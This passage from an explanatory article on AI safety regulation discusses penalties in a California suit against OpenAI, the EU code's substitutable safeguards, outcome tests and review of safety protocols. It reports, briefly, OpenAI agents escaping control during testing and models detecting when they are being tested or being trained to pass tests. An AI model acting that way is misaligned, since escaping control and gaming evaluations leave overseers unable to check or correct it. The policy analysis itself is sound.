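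The same is true of the suit against OpenAI, in which California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint states that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, and giving up the profits could cost OpenAI far more.

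### Designs meant to avoid both faults

Letting companies replace listed measures with others, as the EU code does for security, is a good way to deal with lists going out of date, but officials have to judge each substitute mostly from the company's own description of it.

To guard against box-ticking, a list of measures needs to be paired with a test of the outcome. In the EU code, each measure serves a broader commitment, such as keeping risks acceptable, and Campos argues that this makes any single measure harder to game. However, signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must do so in advance, which CSET values because it keeps them from relaxing the criteria just before a release. They can still make the criteria too lax when they first write them.

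Officials could themselves set the result a model must achieve, such as a limit on how often skilled testers can get weapons instructions from it within a fixed time. That would be stricter, but officials would need to change the test often, because developers could train their models to pass it and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

Regular review can keep a list current if it covers the safeguards themselves. From 2027 California's technology department will recommend updates to SB 53 every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The EU code's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" protocol works as a kind of continuous review, and Campos expects that standard to move with the frontier. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them loosen their safeguards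 together and so lower the standard. A fixed list of minimum safeguards would limit how far it could fall.

Zhu proposes making developers list each change to their commitments as well as explain why they revised the protocol, which would be an inexpensive addition. Anthropic already publishes marked-up revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer could still weaken its protocol under such a rule, but officials reviewing the law would have a record of which safeguards companies had dropped.
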